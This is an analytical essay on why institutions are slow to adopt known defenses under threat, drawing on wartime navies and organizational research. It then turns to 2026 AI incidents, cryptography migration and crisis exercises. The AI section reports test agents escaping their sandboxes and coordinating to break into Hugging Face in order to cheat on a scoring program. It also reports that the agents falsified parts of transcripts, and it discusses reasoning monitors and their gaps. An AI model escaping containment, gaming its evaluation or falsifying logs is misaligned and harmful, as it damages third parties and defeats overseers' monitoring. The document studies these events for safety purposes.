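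Parts of the wartime record fit this theory. Nimitz ordered combat information centers three months after the defeat at Savo, and a cabinet committee settled the dispute over the Atlantic air gap in two weeks. But civilian intervention helps only if the civilians want the right thing and keep asking for it, and ministers have less time to intervene during a war, even though they have more reasons to. Churchill resisted moving bombers to the Atlantic for most of 1942, and Lloyd George dropped the matter of convoys for weeks in early 1917.

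Other theories rely on competition between states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states copy the military methods of their most successful rivals because those that don't may be conquered. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) extends the idea to the internal structure of states, arguing that competition can push them toward whatever structure gives them an advantage with the technology of the time. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes "catch-up" between rival militaries as a central part of warfare for millennia. According to The Signal (2025), Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College thinks armed forces copy and counter new technology so quickly that having it first brings little lasting benefit.

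Competition probably pushes militaries to adopt new weapons more effectively than new defenses. An army that meets a new weapon can see what it does and may even capture one. The benefit of a convoy is much harder to see, because most ships in a successful convoy arrive without having seen a submarine. Competition also works partly by destroying states that adapt too slowly. Over a century, this could leave only states with good institutions, but it does not ensure that any particular admiral will act within six weeks.

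New technology creates losers at home, who resist it. Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of "creative insecurity", from *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), is that countries innovate most when their leaders worry more about foreign enemies than about these domestic conflicts. He was explaining national progress in science and technology over decades, but weighing external threats against internal conflicts may also help explain how rival military services behave. In 1942 General Arnold resisted giving up heavy bombers partly because he suspected that Admiral King would misuse them. Both men wanted to defeat Germany, but the rivalry between their services still affected where the aircraft went.

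### Reasons to expect difficulty

Officers at war often learn slowly, even though they get constant evidence about what works. Stephen Rosen explained why in *Winning the Next War* (1991). A staff learns by comparing its results with some measure of success, so it can improve its methods as it fights if that measure fits the aim of the war. If the measure is wrong, more fighting produces more misleading results, and somebody has to realize that the staff is counting the wrong thing.

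For example, suppose a navy's patrols sink three submarines in a month while submarines sink 100 merchant ships. If the same warships had escorted convoys, they would have sunk one submarine and lost 30 merchant ships. A staff that counts destroyed submarines will conclude that patrols work three times as well as escorts, even though escorts get far more cargo across. This may help explain why officers preferred hunting submarines in 1917 and 1942, and why Coastal Command kept its Liberators over the Bay of Biscay.

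Rosen's argument explains less about the Admiralty's delay in early 1917. Its staff did count lost shipping, which was close to the right measure. The terrible losses showed that the current policy was failing, but not whether convoys would do better. The staff needed results from actual convoys to judge that, and it had few that it considered relevant until ships in the French coal trade began sailing in convoy.

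Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a major innovation takes money and organizational change. Rich states can afford expensive equipment, but wealth helps less when a force has to reorganize, and old services with settled ideas about their main task may find this especially hard. The theory fits the contrast between degaussing, which changed little about how a ship worked, and the combat information center, which changed the jobs of dozens of people on board. It fits Russia's lack of bomber shelters poorly, because light shelters needed little money or reorganization. Horowitz was explaining how major innovations spread among states, so his theory wasn't meant to cover small defenses like these.

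Moving quickly can also do harm. In *Dangerous Changes* (2022), Kendrick Kuo describes how the leaders of a military service with growing commitments and shrinking resources may gamble on a new way of fighting, and cut older abilities to pay for it before they know whether it works. Between the world wars, the British army built armored brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. The Germans combined all three. In the North African desert in 1941 and 1942, the British tank brigades did badly and had to recover older methods. In a dissertation, Kuo (2022) concludes that innovation is not a reliable measure of military power, and that the abilities a force loses may matter as much as the ones it gains.

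Kuo's theory is about choices in peacetime, when a service cannot learn from battle that it has made a mistake. It still gives some support to Jellicoe, who did not want to weaken the Grand Fleet for an untested system. But borrowing six destroyers for a few days would not have required giving up any older capability. The danger Kuo describes is a reason to run small trials early and to keep the old methods until the results are in.

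Nobody knows how often hurried change does harm, because researchers have seldom looked for it. Rosen searched for clear cases of harmful innovation in the US military and reported finding none. Adam Grissom, reviewing the field in 2006, noticed that scholars counted a change as an innovation only if it had made a force more effective. Excluding harmful changes makes innovation look better than it is, while the focus on famous delays makes militaries look slower than they are.

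### The threat-rigidity hypothesis

In 1981 the organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threat makes people and organizations fall back on what they already know. They based this hypothesis, called threat rigidity, on a review of earlier studies. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied it to a company that was laying off workers. They defined a threat as an external event that people expect to harm their vital interests.

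Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 article, describes two changes that follow a threat. People pay attention to fewer things and use fewer sources of information. Control also passes to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. Both changes make the organization more likely to do whatever it has practiced most. Staw and his coauthors expected this pattern in individuals, groups and whole organizations.

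The captains off Guadalcanal who stopped combining reports under fire are a good example of narrowed attention. Moving that job to the combat information center addressed the problem without requiring the captains to be less frightened.

The hypothesis predicts that a threatened group will unite behind its leaders and ignore dissent if it blames an outside enemy and expects to win. If it blames its own organization or expects to lose, unity should break down and dissent should grow. The Admiralty's behavior in 1917 is roughly consistent with this. The staff stood by its case against convoys in January, while it still believed in its methods, and Duff dropped his opposition in late April, when Jellicoe expected disaster. But Duff also had better evidence by then, which may be why he changed his mind.

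Falling back on a practiced response can also be right. As Psych Safety points out, Staw and his coauthors thought rigidity could help an organization survive if its old methods still suited the problem, and could destroy it if they did not. Britain's quick start with convoys in 1939 is an example of the first case, because convoys were by then the Royal Navy's usual response to submarines.

The British example also shows a weakness in the hypothesis, which can be made to fit either decision. A historian can describe the Admiralty's refusal to start convoys in 1916 as clinging to patrols, but could have described the opposite choice as frightened admirals returning to a centuries-old custom. A fair test has to identify an organization's most practiced response before the threat arrives. For the officers of 1916 it was probably patrolling, because none of them had served in the convoys of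 the age of sail.

### What the experiments found

Experiments can identify the practiced response in advance and create the threat on purpose. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly did this in 1985 with groups of business students running companies in a management simulation. They made some decisions more threatening by raising the possible financial loss and shortening the time available. Groups under threat used less information, but control did not pass to fewer people. The groups may have used less information because they had less time to discuss it, rather than because they were afraid.

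Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the claim about control more directly. They recruited 78 men at a US Navy technical school and told each one that he would work with a partner shown on a screen. The partner was actually a recording, of a higher-ranking lieutenant for half the men and a lower-ranking seaman for the others. Each man repeatedly judged which of two checkerboard patterns had more white. After each judgment, he learned his partner's answer, which usually differed from his own, and made a final choice.

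The experimenters told some of the men that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task and that only their own final answers would count for the team. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents, but the experimenters released no gas. If threat concentrates authority, the men who outranked their partner should have listened to him less under threat. The table shows how often the men deferred to their partner when they disagreed.

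| | No threat | Threat of tear gas |
|---|---|---|
| Partner had higher rank | 43% | 59% |
| Partner had lower rank | 27% | 41% |

Both groups listened more under threat, and by similar amounts. This is evidence against the idea that fear makes leaders ignore their subordinates. However, the patterns had no correct answer, so the men may just have trusted their own judgment less. The men threatened with gas also had greater responsibility for the result, and either could have caused the change.

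The increased deference of the junior men could be dangerous. Driskell and Salas describe an earlier experiment in which airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. The result shows how far a subordinate may defer in an emergency, but there was no calm flight for comparison, so it does not show that the emergency made the deference worse.

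Judging patterns is also very different from running a warship. Kamphuis (2010) notes that simple tasks like this are easy to control but leave out the complexity of real teamwork and members' dependence on each other. Results do seem to change when the task is harder. Three-person teams that had to plan together, under the threat that the oxygen in their room might fall, discussed less and had more controlling leaders. Group size may also matter, because one partner's advice is easier to hear than a large staff's.

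Threat may also damage a group's reasoning without changing who is in charge. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* describes a simulated conflict in which groups solved problems less well after large increases in perceived threat. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a decision. Members who felt threatened, rather than challenged, held on more firmly to their first opinions and handled information with more bias. In this research, people feel challenged when they think they can meet the demands on them, and threatened when they think they cannot. Two staffs facing the same enemy could therefore react differently if only one thought it could cope.

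### Losses, regret and learning

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, seems to contradict threat rigidity. It holds that people usually avoid risks when they expect to gain and take them when they expect to lose. For example, many people would choose a certain $500 over an even chance of $1,000, but would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 to avoid a certain loss of $500. On this theory, an admiral who expects heavy losses should be more willing to try something new.

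*Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty* (Zürn, Buder and Unfried, 2024) tested which effect was stronger. In the study, 150 Americans read six short business stories in which a company faced either a threat or an opportunity, and said whether the company should innovate. They chose to innovate in 72 percent of the opportunities and 65 percent of the threats. With 150 new participants, the figures were 77 and 58 percent. Threat therefore made people less willing to innovate, but most still chose to.

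The gap was wider in the second experiment, probably because the researchers had first asked people how much they would regret an innovation that failed. People expected to regret failure more when the company was under threat, but accounting for regret reduced the effect of threat by only about 3 percent, so regret can't explain much of it. Zürn and colleagues also found that threat made innovation look somewhat less risky compared with doing nothing. This could reconcile the two theories, since people who want to gamble when facing losses may see inaction as a gamble too. The participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary companies.

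Other experiments suggest that fear can make people change their minds too readily. In a thesis on decisions under threat, Laycock found that threatened participants did worse on a task but were more responsive to short-term rewards and less likely to keep making the same choice. In a task where the best option could change, they also had higher learning rates. A learning rate, written α, describes how far one result moves a person's estimate:

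new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

Suppose someone thinks an option succeeds half the time and then sees it succeed once. With a learning rate (α) of 0.2, their estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and with a rate of 0.6 it rises to 0.8. A high learning rate helps when conditions have really changed, but it makes people overreact to each result when results vary by chance.

Jellicoe may have overreacted in this way in April 1917, when he counted two sinkings against the Scandinavian convoy trial. Two losses in the first weeks were very weak evidence about whether convoys worked, especially without the loss rate for ships sailing alone on the same route. A staff can thus cling to its general policy and still give too much weight to the latest bad news, and both mistakes look like resistance to change from the outside.

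Overall, the experiments give more support to the claim that threat harms the use of information than to the claim that it concentrates control. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than four decades of research, argues that many studies have strayed from the theory's original assumptions. It asks researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions. Until they do, the experiments can't provide a general estimate of how much danger slows an organization down.

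### Releasing resources and changing routines

Clark Gilbert proposed a more precise answer in 2005, after studying how American newspapers responded to digital publishing. He distinguished two kinds of inertia. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* defines resource rigidity as a failure to change where an organization invests, and routine rigidity as a failure to change the processes that use those investments. Gilbert found that newspapers invested heavily in the internet once their managers saw it as a threat. But the same fear led managers to centralize authority and experiment less, and many early sites mostly reproduced the printed paper.

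On this account, danger can prompt an organization to act but also make it act badly. In *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, a study of one newspaper organization, Gilbert found that managers usually didn't respond to an opportunity until they saw it as a threat. The company partly solved the problem by separating its online business from the newspaper. Senior managers could then fund the new unit because they were worried, while the people inside it treated the internet as an opportunity.

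König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate Gilbert's findings with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies. They found cases that did not fit and concluded that he had combined two separate questions, whether managers expect to gain or lose and how much control they feel they have over the outcome. Managers who feared an imminent loss released resources only when they felt a moderate amount of control. Those who felt little control sometimes held on to their resources, which made their routines more rigid. Managers who expected a gain could also release resources if they felt strongly in control. The entry *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* in FORRT's catalog of replications lists the outcome as "mixed".

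A survey-based study of companies points the same way. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* separated the aspects of threat that matter in threat-rigidity theory, such as loss of control, from those that matter in prospect theory, such as likely losses. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not. If likely losses and loss of control lead people to respond differently, a study that measures only "threat" could find that organizations speed up in one industry and become rigid in another.

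### The same distinction in the navies

Neither Gilbert nor König and colleagues studied navies, so applying their work to the world wars is an inference. Still, the distinction between resources and routines fits several of the delays well. In February 1917 the Admiralty moved destroyers south to fight submarines but did not use them to try a convoy. In the spring of 1942 Andrews gained escorts and still asked King to postpone convoys. That summer Coastal Command received new Liberators but did not convert them for the mid-Atlantic.

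In all three cases, danger led to more ships or aircraft before it changed how officers used them. That order could have a simpler explanation than routine rigidity, since a commander can move a destroyer in a day but needs a plan, instructions and cooperation from merchant captains to run a convoy. Andrews also argued, reasonably, that his force was still too small. The Liberators are the strongest evidence for routine rigidity, because Coastal Command already had them.

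The evidence that danger hardened these routines is weaker. Officers preferred hunting submarines before the losses became serious, so the threat may not have strengthened a preference that was already there. The best sign of hardening is the Admiralty's pamphlet of January 1917, which turned a habit into official advice as losses rose. But shipping losses peaked in April, the same month the Admiralty gave up its opposition. If more danger always made routines more rigid, they should have been hardest to change that month.

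The revised theory, which emphasizes control, fits April 1917 better. The danger was obvious in February, but by late April Henderson's count, the French coal trade and American entry into the war had given Duff reason to believe the navy could do something about it. Jellicoe's mood fits the theory less well, because he approved convoys while still expecting disaster.

Gilbert's remedy of a separate unit works better for defenses that don't need the existing organization's resources. A newspaper can hire new people for its website and leave the printing presses alone, and Ukraine's engineers could build acoustic sensors in a garage without taking anything from the air force. But a separate convoy office would still have needed the patrol service's destroyers, so someone above both would have had to decide who got them. The cabinet committee made a similar decision for the air gap. This removed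 the main obstacle to better air cover, even though decisions made at the top look like a bad sign by the standard of threat rigidity.

### How far these threats resemble war

The tear-gas experiment and the newspaper study involve different kinds of danger, so they are relevant to different parts of the adoption lag. A student waiting for gas is somewhat like a captain at Savo, who had minutes to interpret confusing reports while in physical danger. Experiments like this may therefore help explain why crews used new equipment badly in battle. They are less useful for explaining why the Admiralty took months to decide on convoys, because its officers worked in London offices and had time to read papers, ask for figures and sleep.

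Newspaper executives are a closer match for those officers. They too ran large organizations with established methods and had months or years to choose a response. But they risked losing a business rather than a war, and they could sell the company or find another job. Newspapers also lose readers gradually, so managers can choose when to treat the change as an emergency. Britain's leaders in April 1917, by contrast, could estimate how many months of food they had left.

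Military organizations might cope with danger better than the companies in these studies, because they prepare for it. Burke's captains had rehearsed their plan so often that at Cape Saint George their most practiced response was also the best one available. At Savo, Crutchley's captains had no shared plan to fall back on. Experiments with strangers or students can't measure the value of such preparation, and in most of the historical cases nobody can separate its effect from that of better equipment or luck. Preparation could matter a lot, since a force may be able to choose in peacetime which habits its people will return to when they are afraid.

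## What AI incidents and crisis exercises show so far

In 2026 several companies and governments had to respond to concrete dangers from AI. None of them was fighting for survival, so there is still no direct evidence of how institutions behave when an AI is an acute threat. But the dates of these cases give some idea of how long people took to notice a problem and use a defense they already had.

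### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which can take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. Some of the agents got out onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

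METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could cheat on the test.

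This only partly fits the definition of a rogue AI. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes and found a new way onto the internet after staff closed an earlier one. But they were trying to pass a test, not to avoid being shut down, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the test.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to do so. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

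| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the problem |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7 |
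| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | An alert showed unusual account activity | They stopped the tests, linked their own agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot". The company had already had three smaller warnings, and it had not stopped the tests for more than about two days in response to any of them.

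The June 27 decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a hacking test, much as Lieutenant Tyler dismissed the radar echoes at Opana because he was expecting American bombers. Stopping that one test also might not have prevented the break-in. On July 5 the staff stopped the tests and closed the route they had found, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests restarting. The staff had fixed a software flaw without realizing that the agents were working together.

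A more specific defense was to monitor the models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can read it and alert staff to signs of cheating or hacking. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the July tests. It estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

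That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff let the test continue after the alert in June. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI said, however, that the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its monitors read.

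The gap in monitoring was probably due more to inertia than to material constraints. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off safeguards that block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do, but monitoring the models without blocking them would not have spoiled the test. Monitoring does use computing power, and OpenAI said in August that it was spending significantly more on monitoring. Still, the company made monitoring mandatory for tests like these, at least for its most capable models, within about five weeks of discovering its own role in the attack. It may have moved that quickly partly because it paused other work, which freed staff and computers.

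### How OpenAI changed its rules

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quickly. It announced its involvement on July 21 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work using that family of research models. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, but it had missed a version of that model, which it found and shut down on July 29.

The company also paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on August 26, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had delayed its next model, Astra. These were expensive steps for a company with strong competitors. By September 1, six weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI was saying it would soon release Astra broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities initially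 limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether six weeks was enough time to make the new safeguards work or just as long as the company felt it could wait.

The most useful change may be the rule that staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Research on threat rigidity suggests that a frightened company will centralize control, and OpenAI did centralize its incident response. But the 30-minute rule gives more power to whoever is on call.

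These defenses were still incomplete in August. OpenAI was extending its monitoring to every task in which a model uses tools and building a system to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

### The response at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts. By July 16, three days after the intrusion ended, the staff had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day.

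The investigators first tried to use commercial AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one, which is an easy way to shorten the training and organization lag.

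### How far to trust the companies' accounts

METR's investigation provides independent evidence about the agents but not about OpenAI's response. Its team spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned safeguards, so OpenAI is the only source for the estimate of an extra day's warning.

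METR has since called for investigators to check whether a company's fixes address the causes of an incident, a process it says could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's account is more credible because it includes details that embarrassed the company, including the decision in June. But OpenAI also had lawsuits, regulators and investors to consider when it chose what to publish.

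In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to the August report in Axios. All three companies had let models out of their tests by accident, but only OpenAI's response is documented here in enough detail to date each step.

### Replacing weakened cryptography

Websites, banks and governments protect much of their traffic with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate secretly without sharing a key beforehand. It relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards, which rely on different problems and should withstand attacks by future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

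The replacement was therefore available in 2026, when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, and on December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. In it, the companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the NIST standards.

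Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to quantum-resistant encryption (gHale 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The main deadlines predated this warning. New purchases for those systems had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set its own deadline of 2029.

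Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the government's call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but they gave no dates of their own. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their planned switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner.

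Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC advised urgent action but pointed organizations to the timelines it had already published.

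Anthropic and OpenAI, which had found the weaknesses, moved a deadline, while the agencies and the other six companies urged people to hurry. The two companies knew exactly what was wrong and could give orders about their own systems, whereas the NSA's warning covered equipment that many organizations own and run. Some of the other six companies may also have been further ahead with the switch and needed a new date less.

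Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to finish in about six months a job they had scheduled for several years. If they can, the old schedule probably reflected their priorities more than a shortage of engineers. But so far they have only made a promise, as Russia's defense minister once did about building shelters for the country's bombers.

### Why a new deadline protects nobody yet

Even a company that meets its deadline can't protect all its traffic, because the computers at both ends of a connection have to support the new standards. Suppose 80 percent of users' devices and half of the servers those users visit support them. If device support and server support are unrelated, 40 percent of connections will use the new cryptography (0.8 × 0.5). A convoy, by contrast, protected its ships even if others sailed alone.

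The NSA has asked organizations to list where they use the old algorithms, update their key management systems and identify equipment they can't update. This work could take much longer than deciding to switch, especially at power companies and other operators with few security staff. Some of the harm from waiting is also permanent. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Anyone who has stored a message can try to decrypt it years afterwards, even if its owner has since switched to better cryptography.

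There are still reasons not to rush every system. Officials said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", and the head of the British agency recommended a measured approach for most users. The new standards might also have weaknesses. That same week, Anthropic published separate research that made it "somewhat less confident" in the long-run mathematical security of two of them, though it had found no practical way to break either. In response, the British agency told organizations to keep to their existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

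Security experts recommend designing systems so that their owners can easily replace one algorithm with another. This resembles giving soldiers the first decent helmet and replacing it when a better one is ready. If owners can switch easily, uncertainty about the new standards is a weaker excuse for keeping algorithms that researchers know are flawed.

Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the companies and governments involved took to act on them. If the two companies meet their new deadline, they will have switched about three years after the first standards were published in 2024. The federal government will have taken about six years if it meets its own deadline. For some of those years, the main reason to switch was the threat from a quantum computer that did not yet exist.

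### Crisis exercises

OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the computers they ran on. If a rogue AI were running on computers around the world, governments would probably have to act. Most of the evidence about how they might respond comes from exercises.

In the "Day After" exercises run by the research organization RAND, participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They receive a scenario that is both an emergency and a sign of where AI is heading, and recommend what the government should do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario closest to a rogue AI, the cyberattack by AI agents described earlier.

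By the time Girven described the series, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 players per session. Not all the scenarios involve loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants about people using AI to create dangerous viruses.

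Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND's European branch developed the exercises with help from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full day of scenarios in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

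These exercises test only a small part of the adoption lag. A RAND session ends with a recommendation, so it doesn't show whether an agency could carry that recommendation out. A similar exercise about the Atlantic air gap would have ended when the British cabinet committee ordered the Liberators converted, months before the aircraft could close the gap.

The sessions also begin after someone has decided that the problem is serious enough to convene the president's top advisers. At OpenAI, recognizing how serious the problem was took longer than acting on it. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the discovery that its agents had attacked another company, but stopping the tests took about a day.

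A two-hour limit makes it hard to put off a decision the way Lloyd George's War Cabinet put off convoys for a month in 1917, so exercises probably make governments look faster than they would be. Players also know that they are in a game, which could bias their choices either way. They may be more willing than real officials to shut down a network, because they will never have to explain the damage to a hospital that relied on it. But they may also be less willing to take drastic steps, because they aren't frightened.

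Four runs are also too few to establish how officials usually decide. If half of all possible groups of players would choose to shut down a network, four groups picked at random would all choose the shutdown one time in sixteen, and all reject it just as often.

### Emergency plans

A usable emergency plan has to specify the signal that triggers it, who can act and how long they have. OpenAI's new rules for severe alerts come close to this within one company. A national plan would need to specify the same things for networks and data centers with many owners. It would also need to specify who could authorize the more drastic steps that Gruetzemacher describes, such as cutting off power supplies.

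*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers practical tools for officials who want to prepare for loss of control of AI. It cites legal frameworks such as California's Senate Bill 53 and the proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act as signs of growing political attention.

Any government plan also depends on officials hearing about an incident in time. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking in July, and Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Even officials with strong emergency powers could therefore be unaware of an incident until the company announces it publicly.

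Exercises can expose gaps like this before a crisis, and they may be more valuable as practice than as evidence. A RAND exercise could help officials as rehearsal helped Burke's captains only if the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis took part, and did so more than once.

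## Whether the wartime record carries over to rogue AI

The world wars lend support both to people who expect governments to act in time against a rogue AI and to people who expect them to be late.

### The two arguments

The optimistic argument is roughly this:

1. If a rogue AI threatened a country's survival, its leaders would recognize the danger.
2. Leaders who recognize a mortal danger free money and equipment, remove legal and commercial obstacles, and put someone in charge.
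3. AI can speed up the defenders' remaining work, such as analyzing attacks and repairing software.
4. So the defenders would protect what matters before the harm became fatal.

The pessimistic argument starts from the naval record:

1. In 1917 and 1942, commanders with legal authority, a visible enemy and a known remedy still lost months.
2. People facing a rogue AI would probably have less authority, a less visible enemy, a less certain remedy and less time.
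3. So they would probably be late too, unless they had prepared beforehand.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Recent evidence suggests a smaller gain. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take "several years" to change their cryptography, and now aim to do it in six months. If "several" meant three to five, the new schedule is six to ten times faster, but they have yet to meet it.

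Danger frees resources, but it is less effective at changing how people use them, as the navies found. It can also remove commercial obstacles. After the July break-in, for example, OpenAI stopped training and delayed a model. Putting one person or committee in charge helps only if they choose well. The cabinet committee on the Atlantic air gap did, but Churchill at first did not.

AI can speed up technical work, as it did when Hugging Face analyzed its break-in within hours. But suppose a power company needs two weeks to write a software fix, six weeks to test it on its equipment, and four weeks to get approval and schedule the shutdowns. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total only falls from twelve weeks to just over ten. The company would save far more time by agreeing in advance on shorter tests and faster approvals for emergencies.

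The pessimists' account of the navies is only partly right. Andrews had no authority over the destroyers he needed in 1942, and in early 1917 Jellicoe and Duff did not believe convoys would work. Other defenses, such as gas hoods, reached the troops within weeks. The wartime record does not show that institutions are usually late, so the pessimists' argument depends more on how a rogue AI would differ from a wartime enemy.

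### Speed

Shipping losses nearly tripled from January to April 1917, but they could not have kept growing at that rate, because Germany had to build each new submarine and train its crew. A rogue AI that could copy itself would need only more computers, which it might rent or steal. Defenders can copy software too, and a repair that works on one computer can reach millions of others within days, but the owners of those computers have to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. This difference in speed supports the pessimists, except where owners have already agreed to automatic repairs.

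A simple model shows how much more a delay costs when harm is growing. Suppose that nobody has any protection for the first *D* months, that coverage then rises evenly from zero to 100 percent over the next *R* months, and that the defense works perfectly for everyone who has it. If the harm stays constant, the total loss, measured in months of losses at the initial rate, is

*L* = *D* + *R*/2

because on average half the targets are unprotected while coverage is rising. With a delay of three months and a rollout of six, the defenders lose the equivalent of six months of initial losses.

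Now suppose that the harm doubles every *T* months. Multiplying the rate of harm at each moment by the share of targets still unprotected, and adding up the results, gives

*L* = 2^(*D*/*T*) × (2^(*R*/*T*) − 1) / (*k*²*R*) − 1/*k*, where *k* = 0.693/*T*

The last column of this table uses a doubling time of three months.

| Delay (*D*) | Rollout (*R*) | Loss if harm is constant | Loss if harm doubles every 3 months |
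|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 | 14.4 |
| 1.5 months | 6 months | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 | 8.2 |

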